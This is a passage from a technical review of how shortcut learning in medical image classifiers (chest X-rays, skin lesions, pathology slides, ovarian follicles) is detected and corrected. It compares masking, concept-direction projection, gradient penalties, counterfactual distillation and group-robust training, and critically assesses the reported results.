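The underlying network had an AUC of 88.1 percent without either addition. Shu and colleagues also report in their slides that the hybrid detected 69.7 percent of atelectasis (partial lung collapse) cases, compared with 63.8 percent for the underlying network.

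Most of the improvement in AUC came from separating the attention maps. The expert outlines raised the F-score by a further 1.8 points, which is within the variation between runs. Separating the maps does not protect against shortcuts, because a network could keep them separate by using a different spurious mark for each finding. Shu and colleagues recognise the risk of shortcut learning when no expert guides the attention.

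The team describes the hybrid as generalising better because its AUC fell by only 1.5 points between validation and test images, compared with 2.5 for the underlying network, but both sets of images came from the same collection. The hybrid was also the most robust to random noise added to the test images, but adding noise to the whole X-ray doesn't test whether a network uses the background. Without a test that changes or removes a suspected shortcut, the study can't show whether reliance on it fell.

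### Shortcuts inside the lungs

Even if the penalty works perfectly, a network can still use anything inside the mask. Breathing tubes, feeding tubes and monitor wires often cross the chest. They are more common in very sick patients, so they can predict severe disease without being signs of it. The planted shapes in the ISNet experiments were all in the background, so those results provide no evidence that the method would keep a network from relying on a tube that crosses the lungs.

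Image texture is even harder to exclude, because machines and processing methods affect the lungs as well as the background. Zech and colleagues found traces of the hospital in most regions of the NIH X-rays, so a lung mask would hide the corner marker but leave many other traces. The X-ray view also affects the apparent shape of the chest and heart. In the British training data, 83 percent of the COVID-19 images used the antero-posterior view, compared with 65 percent of the others. The best network in that study raised more false alarms on antero-posterior images when trained on cropped X-rays than when trained on whole ones.

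Tighter masks would help with some of this. Faruqui and Dubey use separate boxes for each abnormality, so their penalty also applies to a tube elsewhere in the lungs. They point out that a rectangle around a lesion also encloses normal tissue, and it could enclose part of a tube too. No outline can separate a lesion from the texture of the image. Bassi and colleagues compared ISNet's heatmaps with lesions marked by a radiologist who had not seen the heatmaps, and found a correlation. This suggests that the network used diseased areas, but it may have relied partly on the image texture in those areas.

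Bassi, Cavalli and Decherchi propose explanation distillation, which doesn't need a mask. It trains a student network to reproduce the LRP heatmaps of a teacher network that does not use the shortcut. They tested it on handwritten digits whose colour predicted the digit in training, so the shortcut lay on the object itself. When the colours no longer matched, the student was right 98.2 percent of the time, compared with 92.1 percent for a student that copied the teacher's internal features. The heatmaps therefore provided a benefit beyond that of having a good teacher. For chest X-rays, the difficulty would be finding a teacher that ignores tubes and scanner texture.

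## Skin images: locating artefacts and removing them from the model's representation

Photographs of skin lesions often contain things a clinic added. In the widely used public collection of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), some images show a ruler or pen marks on the skin, and many show a large coloured patch at the edge. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) describes the patches as colour calibration charts, while later papers call them bandages. In the 21,804 images Nauta and colleagues downloaded, 46 percent of the benign lesions had a patch and none of the malignant ones did.

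Rulers and pen marks, by contrast, appear more often beside malignant lesions, probably because doctors measure and mark the lesions that worry them. Like chest drains, pen marks are absent in patients whom no specialist has examined yet.

These objects usually lie beside the lesion, so a mask could exclude most of them. Researchers have also tried either painting the artefact out of the training images or removing its trace from the network's internal representation.

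### Inserting and removing coloured patches

Nauta and colleagues trained a VGG-16 network to separate benign from malignant lesions, then changed only the patches in the test images. They removed patches with an inpainting network, trained on patch-free skin to fill holes in a picture with plausible content. They added patches by cutting them out of benign images and pasting them into malignant ones. They discarded images where the patch overlapped the lesion, which left 361 of 492.

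They then painted the patches out of the training images as well and retrained the classifier. The table shows the share of test images that each version classified correctly.

| Test images | Original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, with their own patch | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| The same images, patch painted out | 78.8% | 99.3% |
| Malignant, no patch | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| The same images, patch pasted in | 19.1% | 51.2% |

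The original network relied heavily on the patches. When a patch was added beside malignant lesions that the network had classified correctly, it reclassified about 78 percent of them as benign. Retraining lowered this share, the spurious score for malignant images, to 39 percent. When the team painted skin over the same places instead, the predictions hardly changed, so the patches themselves caused the errors, not the loss of whatever they covered.

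The patches had also made the original network look better than it was. It correctly classified 75 percent of all benign test images, but only 54 percent of those without a patch. Part of that gap exists because the lesions with patches were easier to classify. Even with the patches painted out, the network correctly classified 79 percent of them.

Surprisingly, the retrained network still treated patches as a sign of a benign lesion, although it had never seen one in training. Nauta and colleagues suggest that the patches were so unlike the training images that the predictions became unreliable. Inpainting may also have introduced a new cue, since the team had inpainted only benign training images. They tested for this by inpainting random areas of patch-free test images, and saw little sign of it. But the share of malignant lesions recognised fell by 7.5 percentage points in the retrained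 network and by 3.2 in the original, which would be consistent with the retrained network having learned a weak link between inpainted skin and benign lesions.

No explanation method contributed to this correction. The team already knew about the patches, and another group's program had outlined them by their colour. The approach works only for artefacts that someone has noticed and can cut out of the picture.

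### The Reveal to Revise programme

The fullest attempt to make explanations do that work comes from a group at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *Reveal to Revise*, set out a cycle for finding and correcting shortcuts. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* extended it in 2025 with tools for labelling the affected images. The cycle has five stages:

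1. Reveal: cluster the network's explanations to find unusual ways of reaching a diagnosis.
2. Model the bias: find a direction in the network's internal representation that corresponds to the artefact.
3. Annotate: use that direction to find more images with the artefact and to outline it in each.
4. Revise: correct the network.
5. Re-evaluate: test it with and without the artefact, and start again if other shortcuts turn up.

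### Clustering heatmaps to find odd strategies

The first stage uses Spectral Relevance Analysis. The program computes an LRP heatmap for every image of one class, such as melanoma, and measures how similar each heatmap is to the others. It keeps the strongest similarities in a matrix A and computes the normalised graph Laplacian,

L = I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2),

where I is the identity matrix and D is a diagonal matrix that holds each image's total similarity to the others. If the heatmaps fell into k completely separate groups, exactly k eigenvalues of L would be zero. In practice, a few eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump suggest how many groups there are. The matching eigenvectors give each image a short list of coordinates, and a standard clustering algorithm groups images whose coordinates are close. A person then looks at each group and works out what its images have in common.

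Anders and colleagues adapted this to collections with hundreds of classes. Their program scores each class by how far apart its clusters lie relative to their spread, so a person can start with the classes where some images stand out most.

Comparing heatmaps pixel by pixel works only if the artefact appears in the same place in each image. In a ResNet50 network trained on ISIC images, pixel comparison found melanoma images with a black circle, produced by the microscope, around the lesion. Images with rulers were scattered across the map because a ruler can be anywhere in the image. They formed a cluster when the team compared the relevance of the network's internal features instead of pixels. Comparing internal features also revealed a cluster of coloured patches among ordinary moles, and clusters of pen marks and light reflections among benign keratoses, a type of harmless growth.

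The programme also clusters the network's neurons by the images they are relevant for, and shows the image parts that matter most to each neuron. This revealed a shortcut in hand X-rays that clustering the images had missed. Radiographers place a lead letter "L" beside the hand. The dataset's makers had scaled all hands to a similar size, so the letter looks larger beside a small child's hand, and its size indicates the child's age. This is a better example of discovery than the patches and rulers, which other researchers had already described.

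Clustering can miss a shortcut that is too common to stand out as an outlier. When the team added a burst of noise to half of the heart recordings with one diagnosis, those recordings formed a large, ordinary-looking group. Another method, which splits each class into typical prediction strategies, revealed the shortcut.

### Fitting a direction to the artefact

Once a person has identified some images with the artefact, the program fits a concept activation vector to the activations a(x) that one layer produces for each image x. The vector is usually the weights of a linear classifier, often a support vector machine, that separates images with the artefact from those without it.

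Those weights are good for telling the two sets apart, but they may not point from one set to the other, because the classifier also uses its weights to cancel out noise. The alternative is the pattern direction:

h = (1 / nσ²) Σ (a(x) − ā)(t(x) − t̄),

where t(x) is 1 if image x has the artefact and 0 if not, σ² is the variance of t, n is the number of images, and bars mark averages. With yes-or-no labels, this is simply the average activation with the artefact minus the average without it.

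Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, measured how much the choice of direction matters. They planted artefacts in images, recorded how the activations changed, and compared the average change with each fitted direction. In a VGG-16 network, the cosine similarity (1 is a perfect match) was above 0.9 for the pattern direction and below 0.6 for the directions from linear classifiers. Heatmaps of the directions did not reveal this difference, because for the planted artefacts the good and poor directions highlighted the same parts of the image.

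### Labelling images and pixels

The direction can now help with labelling. The program takes the dot product of each image's activations with the direction, h·a(x), and ranks the images by the result. A person checks the top-ranked images, corrects their labels and refits the direction, repeating this until the labels stop changing.

The ranking works well for natural artefacts if the team picks a suitable layer. An image with a coloured patch or a ruler nearly always ranked above one without. The AUC was 0.99 or more in every layer tested in two convolutional networks. For pacemakers in chest X-rays, the AUC was 0.98 in the tenth convolutional layer of VGG-16 but only 0.70 in the fourth. The rankings also revealed rulers and pacemakers that the existing labels had missed. But the team had fitted these directions with existing labels, so the figures don't measure how well the process works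 from the handful of images a cluster might supply.

To outline the artefact, the program runs LRP backwards from the product h·a(x) instead of from the diagnosis. This produces a heatmap of the artefact, which is converted into a mask with a brightness threshold. For a planted timestamp, the best masks had an intersection over union of 0.60 in VGG-16 and 0.68 in ResNet50. For a planted black circle, the intersection over union never exceeded 0.16, because the networks responded to the circle's edge rather than the dark area the researchers had outlined.

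### Removing the direction by projection

Anders and colleagues call their family of corrections Class Artifact Compensation, or ClArC. The projective version needs no training. It inserts a step after the chosen layer that replaces the activations a with

a′ = a − [v·(a − z)]v,

where v is the artefact's direction, scaled to length one, and z is the average activation of images without the artefact. Every image then has the same value along v, and nothing changes at right angles to it. The method assumes that everything else the network knows lies at right angles to v.

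An example shows what happens when that assumption holds and when it fails. Suppose a layer produces two numbers, p and m, where p is 3 if the image has a patch and 0 if not, and m is 1 for a malignant lesion and −1 for a benign one. The network computes the score m − p and reports cancer when it is above zero. It classifies every lesion without a patch correctly, but a malignant lesion with a patch scores 1 − 3 = −2, so the network classifies it as benign.

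The artefact's true direction is (1, 0). If half of the patch-free images are malignant, their average is (0, 0), and the projection sets p to zero. The malignant lesion with a patch moves from (3, 1) to (0, 1) and gets the correct score of 1.

Now suppose the researchers estimate the direction by subtracting the average of the patch-free images from the average of the patched ones. Because all the patches are on benign lesions, as in ISIC, the result is (3, −1) instead of (3, 0). This is only 18 degrees from the true direction (cosine 0.95). After the projection, the score is 0.2p + 0.6m.

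| Lesion | Original score | Corrected, true direction | Corrected, direction 18° off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant, no patch | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Malignant, patch | −2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Benign, no patch | −1 | −1 | −0.6 |
| Benign, patch | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Removing the slightly wrong direction still corrects the classification of the malignant lesion with a patch. But it also removes 40 percent of the weight on the disease signal and leaves the benign lesion with a patch exactly on the decision boundary, with no evidence that it is benign. The Berlin group calls this kind of loss collateral damage.

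The error came from comparing sets of images that differed in diagnosis as well as in patches. Comparing benign lesions with and without patches gives (3, −1) − (0, −1) = (3, 0), which is correct. Anders and colleagues also take the difference within one class in their own two-dimensional illustration. A later variant, reactive projection, limits the damage by correcting only images that seem to contain the artefact.

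### Penalising the gradient along the direction

Dreyer and colleagues retrain the upper part of the network instead. Let f be the output as a function of the layer's activations. If a little of the artefact's direction h is added to the activations, the output changes at the rate ∇f·h, the product of the gradient and the direction. The training objective penalises the square of this rate:

total loss = classification loss + λ(∇f(a(x))·h)².

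Squaring makes the penalty the same whether the artefact raises or lowers the score. The layers up to the chosen one stay fixed during this training, because changing them would shift the artefact's direction while training was reducing the network's sensitivity to the old one. The penalty can also apply to one diagnosis at a time, which is useful if a feature is spurious for one diagnosis but legitimate for another.

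In the example, the gradient is the pair of weights, (−1, 1). With the true direction, the penalty is (−1)² = 1, and training can bring it to zero by setting the weight on p to zero without changing the weight on m. With the direction (3, −1), scaled to length one, the penalty is 1.6. It reaches zero only when the weight on p is a third of the weight on m, which again puts the benign lesion with a patch on the boundary. A real network has many more dimensions and can partly compensate by using other features. Even so, accuracy on images with the artefact rose with λ only up to a point and then fell.

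### Results for planted artefacts

*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* tested the corrections on four medical datasets, each with one planted artefact. The team added a black circle to 20 percent of the melanoma images in ISIC, a timestamp to 10 percent of the diseased images in HyperKvasir (endoscopic images of the digestive tract), and extra brightness to 10 percent of the X-rays showing enlarged hearts in a subset of CheXpert. In PTB-XL, a collection of electrocardiograms, they added noise to half of the recordings of patients with a thickened left ventricle.

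The table covers the three image datasets. The first figure in each cell is accuracy on clean test images, and the second is accuracy when every test image contains the artefact.

| Network and artefact | No correction | Projection | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, black circle | 87% → 28% | 82% → 59% | 86% → 76% |
| ResNet50, timestamp | 97% → 62% | 83% → 92% | 97% → 96% |
| ResNet50, brightness | 81% → 44% | 72% → 76% | 82% → 79% |
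| VGG-16, black circle | 85% → 25% | 42% → 58% | 82% → 64% |
| VGG-16, timestamp | 97% → 67% | 78% → 88% | 96% → 95% |
| VGG-16, brightness | 83% → 53% | 77% → 78% | 83% → 82% |
| Transformer, black circle | 81% → 27% | 81% → 30% | 81% → 31% |
| Transformer, timestamp | 93% → 42% | 93% → 43% | 93% → 42% |
| Transformer, brightness | 80% → 25% | 80% → 32% | 80% → 31% |

In the two convolutional networks, the gradient penalty removed most of the reliance on the artefact and barely reduced accuracy on clean images. Projection also reduced the reliance, but it made the networks much less accurate on clean images. In VGG-16, accuracy on clean skin images fell from 85 to 42 percent. The reactive version kept it at 84 percent.

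Both corrections failed in the transformer. The gradient penalty reduced the network's average sensitivity along the fitted direction to 0.00 for all three artefacts, as intended, but the artefacts still distorted its predictions almost as much as before. The most likely reason is that a single direction captured only part of how the transformer represents the artefact, much as Achara and colleagues found when they tried to remove information about sex from their networks. The sensitivity score cannot measure the rest because it is computed from the same direction.

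When the noise was present in the electrocardiograms, the network wrongly reported a thickened ventricle 43 percent of the time without correction, 9 percent with the gradient penalty and 2 percent with projection.

The brightness results are relevant to scanner effects because neither brightness nor a scanner effect has an outline that a mask could follow. Dreyer and colleagues compared the Right for the Right Reasons penalty, which uses a mask, with a penalty along the artefact's direction, on hand X-rays that they had brightened for one age group. The first penalty, whose mask had to cover the whole image, left VGG-16's accuracy on brightened images unchanged at 49.8 percent, while the second raised it to 77.7 percent. They also hid a barely visible message in the lowest bits of the pixel values of skin images. On these images, the directional penalty raised accuracy from 34.9 to 57.0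 percent, still well below the corrected network's 74.3 percent on clean images. A scanner's signature is probably harder to correct than either artefact, because nobody can add it to an image at will to check the direction.

The 2025 team tested whether masks made by the explanation method can replace exact ones. They ran the Right for the Right Reasons penalty with the true outline of each planted artefact, and again with masks computed from the fitted direction. In VGG-16, the computed masks did about as well, with 70 to 73 percent against 73 percent for images with the black circle, and 94 to 95 percent against 96 percent for the timestamp. In ResNet50, they were 5 to 8 points worse. Explanation methods can therefore do much of the outlining, at least when the researchers know which images to start from.

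### Results for natural artefacts

*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* finds, retrieves and outlines natural artefacts, but reports correction scores only for planted ones. The evidence on correcting natural artefacts comes from the 2023 paper, in which Pahde and colleagues corrected a VGG-16 skin classifier for pen marks, coloured patches and rulers in turn, using the Right for the Right Reasons penalty with computed masks. They tested each correction by cutting the artefact out of real images and pasting it into others.

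| Artefact | Relevance on the artefact | Accuracy with the artefact pasted in |
|---|---|---|
| Pen marks | 18.4% → 14.6% | 71.8% → 72.4% |
| Coloured patches | 45.5% → 15.7% | 71.5% → 74.5% |
| Rulers | 24.2% → 8.5% | 68.7% → 71.8% |

Accuracy on unaltered images was 80.1 percent before the three corrections and 79.9 percent after. Heatmap relevance on patches and rulers fell by about two thirds, but accuracy on images with the artefact rose by only three points. Some of the remaining gap may not be due to reliance on the artefact, because a pasted artefact can cover part of the lesion, as the paper acknowledges. Painting skin over the same area, as Nauta and colleagues did, would have separated the two effects.

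Planted artefacts gave much larger gains. With the same penalty, a ResNet-18 network's accuracy rose from 35.6 to 75.7 percent on images with planted text, but only from 76.8 to 77.1 percent on images with coloured patches. The networks had relied far more on the planted text, which left more to correct. Success with planted artefacts therefore does not reliably predict how well a correction will work on a hospital's own data.

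The largest gain on a natural artefact came from the augmentative version of ClArC, which adds the artefact's direction to the activations of all images during further training, so that the artefact no longer predicts the label. For the letter "L" in hand X-rays, it raised ResNet-18's accuracy with the artefact pasted in from 66.6 to 74.4 percent, but relevance on the letter only fell from 23.3 to 21.4 percent. With the planted text in skin images, EfficientNet's accuracy rose from 30.2 to 79.4 percent, while relevance on the text increased slightly. Someone judging by heatmaps alone would have rejected both corrections, although they were among the best.

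### Two methods from 2026 that need fewer labels

The directions in these experiments depended on labels marking which images contain the artefact. In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues use fewer such labels. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a longer list of features, few of which are active for any one image, and reconstructs the original activations from that list. The aim is to represent the artefact with features that don't also represent signs of disease. The method correlates each feature with the presence of the artefact in the labelled images, sets the most correlated 1 percent to zero, and passes the reconstruction to the unchanged final layer.

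The team tested this on ISIC images in which half of the benign lesions but only 0.5 percent of the malignant ones had a coloured patch. With 25 labelled images from each of the four groups, ResNet50's worst-group accuracy rose from 33.5 to 74.9 percent, and its average group accuracy from 71.6 to 83.0 percent. With AlexNet, an older network, worst-group accuracy rose only from 38.6 to 52.8 percent, so the method depends on how well the network separates the patch from the lesion.

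The labels can even come from benign images alone. When 25 benign lesions with a patch and 25 without were used, ResNet50's worst group reached 74.3 percent. The two-dimensional example suggests that so little is lost because the patch cannot be confused with the disease when all the images share a diagnosis. Ahsan and colleagues also found that accuracy stayed level until they had muted more than 70 percent of the features, which they take as a sign that the separation is stable. The paper does not report muting features at random, which would have been a useful check that the choice of features mattered.

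Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues, in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, use a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to assess the classifier's heatmaps, so they don't need labels for the artefact. They start with the training images on which the classifier is most confident, because shortcuts tend to produce confident predictions. In their knee X-rays, 56 percent of the images chosen this way had a spurious tag, compared with 25 percent of a random sample. A program finds clusters of high relevance in each heatmap. The vision-language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, receives the image, the clusters and a short expert description of the diagnosis, and generates written reasoning about whether each cluster covers something relevant. A second prompt turns its answer into yes or no. The rejected clusters become the mask for a Right for the Right Reasons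 penalty.

The knee data had a tag on half of the healthy knees and on 2.5 percent of the arthritic ones. The correction raised worst-group accuracy by 16 points on average over seven runs without lowering overall accuracy. It also improved worst-group accuracy on ISIC images with coloured patches. In the knee test, GPT-5 judged every cluster correctly, compared with 87 percent for GPT-4o, and using it increased the gain in worst-group accuracy to 20 points.

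The team also tried replacing the heatmap clusters with segments from a general program that divides a picture into objects without using the classifier. The language model judged these segments just as accurately, but the gain fell from 16 to 11 points because the program often put the tag and part of the knee into one segment. The difference is about as large as the variation between runs, so it is only weak evidence that the heatmap contributed something beyond the language model's knowledge of what a knee looks like.

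On the skin images, that knowledge may account for most of the effect. The language model rejected nearly every cluster that did not cover the lesion, whether or not it contained a patch. The resulting mask is close to an outline of the lesion, which an ordinary segmentation program could also draw.

### What people still have to supply

In the Reveal to Revise cycle, a person decides whether the candidates the program finds are artefacts. Clustering can identify unusual images or neurons, but *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* points out that an unusual strategy may be a valid one that the network rarely needs. One cluster it found in the melanoma class contained neurons that respond to a bluish tint, which the paper lists as an artefact. However, dermatologists regard a blue-white veil over a lesion as a sign of melanoma. A specialist needs to judge whether those neurons respond to the colour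 of the photograph or to the veil, because removing neurons that respond to the veil would make the classifier worse.

The later stages need less medical knowledge but more knowledge of the artefact. Someone has to check the ranked images, choose the layer in which to fit the direction, and set λ. The team set λ on validation images. As with the chest X-ray penalties, this requires images in which the artefact does not predict the disease. A hospital can easily make such images for a patch, but for a subtle difference between two cameras it may have to photograph the same patients with both.

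Koebler and colleagues instead have an expert contribute at the start, by writing a few sentences about each diagnosis. They concede that experts may find this hard, because experts often recognise a disease by intuition, and that relevant and spurious features sometimes occupy the same part of an image. Eighteen people with a background in data science and some familiarity with medical imaging checked the results, and they agreed with the language model's choice of irrelevant clusters 88 percent of the time. However, people can easily agree on whether a patch or a tag is irrelevant, and neither test included a feature like the bluish tint, which requires medical training to judge.

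## Correction methods with and without explanations compared

The gradient penalty made convolutional skin classifiers rely far less on planted artefacts, but a simpler correction might have worked as well. Delzer and Bender tested this in April 2026 by applying five corrections to the same biased classifiers. They count the projection, the gradient penalty and counterfactual knowledge distillation as explanation methods. Of the other two, one retrains the last layer on balanced data, and the other trains the whole network to reduce its loss on whichever group it handles worst.

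Their conclusion in favour of explanation methods, and of distillation in particular, rests mostly on non-medical images. Six of their nine datasets consist of coloured squares or photographs of celebrities, and the three medical datasets support the conclusion much less clearly.

### Breast-cancer slides and ovarian follicles

Two of the medical datasets come from Camelyon17, a public collection of microscope slides, and the classifier has to detect breast cancer that has spread. The images come from two hospitals, one whose slides look pink and one whose slides look more purple. With the balanced shortcut, 98 percent of the healthy images came from the pink hospital and 98 percent of the tumour images from the purple one. With the one-sided shortcut, the healthy images came equally from both hospitals, but 98 percent of the tumour images came from one of them.

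The one-sided shortcut is less useful to a network. Of the 260 images from the hospital with few tumours, 250 were healthy, so colour nearly determines the diagnosis there. The other hospital supplied 250 healthy images and 490 with tumours, and the network has to use the tissue to tell them apart. Both versions had 1,000 images for training and validation, and a test set with 1,700 images in each of the four groups.

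The third dataset shows ovarian follicles, the sacs in which egg cells develop. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, explain that it comes from toxicity testing, where laboratories count follicles in the female offspring of rats exposed to a chemical. The classifier must separate primordial follicles, which have a single flat layer of granulosa cells around the egg cell, from growing ones, which have more. Growing follicles are usually larger, so size correlates with class even though nobody deliberately introduced the correlation. In this collection, 459 of the 576 growing follicles are large, compared with 155 of the 931 primordial ones.

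Whether follicle size is a spurious feature is debatable, as it was for the brain's outline. Biologists define a follicle's stage by its cell layers, but follicles grow as they mature, so size is partly a consequence of stage. Relying on size does harm when size and stage don't match. A chemical that changed the size of follicles without changing their stage would cause errors in the animals the test is meant to assess.

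### How counterfactual distillation works

The method turns counterfactual images into new training data:

1. An image generator learns from the same biased images as the classifier.
2. For every training and validation image, a program called Smooth Counterfactual Explorer uses the generator to make four altered versions that change the classifier's answer. It blocks changes it has already used, so that the four versions reveal different features.
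3. A teacher compares each altered image with the original and decides whether the true class has changed.
4. If the true class is the same, the classifier changed its answer for a bad reason. The altered image then joins the training data with its original label. The program discards the others.
5. The classifier's last layer trains on the enlarged dataset for up to 20 passes. The team keeps the version whose counterfactuals the teacher accepts most often.

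If the classifier has learned that purple means tumour, the program can make it predict "tumour" by turning a pink, healthy slide purple. The teacher sees that the cells are still healthy and labels the slide healthy, so it enters the training data with that label. Purple healthy slides were rare before, and adding many of them weakens the link between colour and diagnosis. The method's first version, in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023), also added the altered images that the teacher accepted, labelled with the new class. Delzer and Bender leave them out because these images mostly add to groups that are already large.

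The method doesn't require anyone to name the shortcut or label the images that contain it. It can work even when a rare group has no examples, as Bender and colleagues showed on squares and on faces with a watermark. The other four corrections can't be used in that setting because they need examples that break the correlation.

### Two corrections without explanations

Last-layer retraining, also called deep feature reweighting, assumes that a biased network has already learned to recognise the disease but gives the shortcut too much weight in its final decision. The user takes equal numbers of images from the four groups and retrains only the last layer on them. The smallest group limits the size of this set. On the slides, that group had eight training images, so the set contained 32.

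The inventors recommend using images that are new to the network. Delzer and Bender reused training images instead, so that every correction would start from the same data. In most cases the network had memorised all 32 images, so retraining on them could teach it almost nothing. The usual loss for an image is −ln(p), where p is the predicted probability of the correct class, and the size of its gradient with respect to that class's score is 1 − p. An image with p = 0.999 therefore has 500 times less effect on the score than one with p = 0.5. The follicle set contained 372 images, and the network classified only 81.6 percent of them correctly, so retraining had more errors to correct.

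Worst-group training, or Group DRO, changes the goal of training from a low average loss to a low loss in the worst group:

minimise max(L₁, L₂, L₃, L₄),

where L₁ to L₄ are the average losses in the four groups. In practice, the program trains on all groups at once and gives more weight to those where the loss has been high. It also favours small groups by adding C/√n to a group's loss when setting these weights, where n is the group's size and C is a constant. For the balanced slides, the addition is seven times larger for a group of 8 than for one of 392. Unlike last-layer retraining, this method uses all the training images and adjusts every layer. A large network can still memorise eight images, which is why the method also needs strong regularisation.

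Researchers normally use worst-group training from the start. Delzer and Bender instead applied it to networks that had already finished ordinary training, again to keep the starting point equal. They suspect this made it less effective, because the loss was often already close to zero when worst-group training began.

### Results on the medical images

The table gives the average group accuracy, with the worst group's accuracy in brackets. All methods that needed to know which images carried the shortcut received correct labels for it.

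| Correction | Slides, balanced shortcut | Slides, one-sided shortcut | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% (9.2%) | 75.4% (42.1%) | 72.5% (48.1%) |
| Last-layer retraining | 63.2% (23.0%) | 81.8% (60.5%) | 82.7% (70.8%) |
| Worst-group training | 72.6% (53.9%) | 81.0% (75.6%) | 79.2% (66.7%) |
| Projection | 72.1% (62.6%) | 81.5% (65.3%) | 76.6% (66.7%) |
| Gradient penalty | 81.3% (68.7%) | 75.1% (54.9%) | 79.8% (66.7%) |
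| Counterfactual distillation | 78.7% (45.9%) | 75.4% (36.2%) | 83.9% (66.7%) |

The results on the balanced slides favour explanation methods. The gradient penalty raised average accuracy by 26 points and had the highest worst-group accuracy. On the one-sided slides, the gradient penalty and distillation did not improve average accuracy, while the other three corrections each raised it by about six points. On the follicles, distillation had slightly higher average accuracy than last-layer retraining but lower worst-group accuracy.

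Distillation's lead over worst-group training in average group accuracy was much smaller on medical images than on the squares and faces. Averaged over datasets, distillation reached about 86 percent on the squares and faces and worst-group training about 68 percent, while on the three medical datasets the figures were 79.3 and 77.6 percent. In accuracy on the worst group, worst-group training had the highest average of the five corrections on the medical data, 65.4 percent, and distillation had the lowest, 49.6 percent. Delzer and Bender chose average group accuracy as their main measure because they considered no group more important than another. A hospital concerned about patients whose scans break the usual pattern would have good reason to look at the worst group first.

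They could not explain why distillation failed on the one-sided slides. The altered images looked plausible. In some, the cells had changed, and in others it was mainly the colour. But it takes expert knowledge to say what a correct counterfactual of a tumour slide should look like, or whether the teacher judged it properly. The projection worked on the same slides, which suggests that the network did represent the colour difference in a form that a correction could use.

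### What the teacher and the counterfactuals contribute

In these experiments, the teacher, which stood in for a pathologist, was a second network trained on data in which all four groups were the same size. None of the other correction methods received unbiased data, and a hospital with enough of it to train such a teacher could simply use the teacher as its classifier. The other methods did receive correct shortcut labels, which distillation did not. The methods therefore differed in the extra information they received as well as in whether they used explanations.

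Three control experiments by Bender and colleagues help to separate these effects. In the first, which they ran only on the coloured squares, a teacher accepted or rejected images at random. The network then did no better than guessing, so the teacher's judgements matter. In the second, they used the image generator to vary the training images without consulting the classifier. This did not improve results on the balanced slides or the follicles, so extra synthetic images are not enough by themselves.

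In the third, they replaced Smooth Counterfactual Explorer with three older programs. Accuracy on the balanced slides was then between 48.4 and 55.3 percent, compared with 78.7 percent for the full method and 55.3 percent without correction. Evidently, an unbiased teacher was not sufficient either, because the altered images also had to change the right features.

This is fairly good evidence that the counterfactuals caused part of the improvement, but it doesn't establish that they had to be explanations of this particular classifier. A simpler program could recolour each hospital's slides to look like the other's, and the same teacher could check the results. That would also add images to the rare groups, but neither paper includes such a comparison. Unlike distillation, recolouring would require knowing that colour was the problem.

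No pathologist has replaced the teacher in these medical experiments. A person did so successfully for the coloured squares, where the right answer is obvious. With four altered versions of each of 1,000 slides, an expert would have to judge 4,000 pairs. Bender and colleagues call human feedback impractical for thousands of images.

Whether the projection and the gradient penalty rely on explanation depends partly on how explanation is defined. With correct shortcut labels, neither needs a heatmap, because the labels and the network's activations are enough to compute the artefact's direction. Worst-group training uses the same labels differently. The 81.3 percent on the balanced slides is evidence that the gradient penalty uses labels well, but the method did not need an explanation to identify the colour difference first.

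### How firm the ranking is

Delzer and Bender call their work a reproducibility study, but it is not an independent replication. Both are also authors of the 2025 paper, and Bender helped devise distillation. For the balanced slides and the follicles, the two papers give identical accuracies for distillation, the gradient penalty, the projection and worst-group training. The figures for last-layer retraining differ considerably:

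| Average group accuracy | 2025 paper | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced slides, last-layer retraining | 71.9% | 63.2% |
| Follicles, last-layer retraining | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| Follicles, no correction | 65.9% | 72.5% |

Distillation's lead over last-layer retraining on the follicles was therefore 10.6 points in one paper and 1.2 in the other. On the slides it was 6.8 and 15.5 points, respectively. The papers do not reconcile these figures. If one baseline can move by nine points in either direction, a difference of a few points between methods is weak evidence of which is better.

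The follicle test set is also small. The split described in the study leaves about 12 small growing follicles for testing, so one image changes the average group accuracy by about two points, more than the difference between distillation and last-layer retraining. The published percentages suggest a larger group, since 70.8 percent is 17 out of 24 and cannot come from 12 images. With 24 images, a single follicle changes the average by about one point and could account for last-layer retraining's lead in the worst group (70.8 against 66.7 percent).

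Chance also affected the choice of settings. On the slides, each rare group had two validation images, so one image could move the average group accuracy by 12.5 points. This probably hurt the gradient penalty most, because it had many settings to choose from, including the layer, the type of direction and a penalty weight from 0.1 to ten million, and some combinations will classify both rare images correctly by luck. Worst-group training and last-layer retraining had few settings to tune, and distillation chose its version using the teacher's judgements. Even on the follicles, where the validation groups were larger, the projection scored 76.6 percent with the settings chosen on the validation images, but would have scored 81.1 percent with a different type of direction and no other change. Better validation data might therefore improve the explanation methods' results, just as unseen images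 might improve those of last-layer retraining.

The advantage of distillation over last-layer retraining also depends on the network. Bender and colleagues repeated the balanced-slides experiment with UNI, a large network pretrained on pathology images. When they trained only a new final layer, accuracy was 70.6 percent without correction, 73.6 percent with last-layer retraining and 75.2 percent with distillation. Distillation's lead was therefore 1.6 points, compared with 6.8 in their original network. When they fine-tuned all of UNI, the lead was 2.3 points.

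### When the labels come from heatmap clusters

Four of the five correction methods require labels showing which images contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender therefore repeated the comparison with labels from Spectral Relevance Analysis, the Berlin group's method of clustering heatmaps. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so the team had to plot the heatmaps' positions, try many settings and draw the cluster boundaries by hand.

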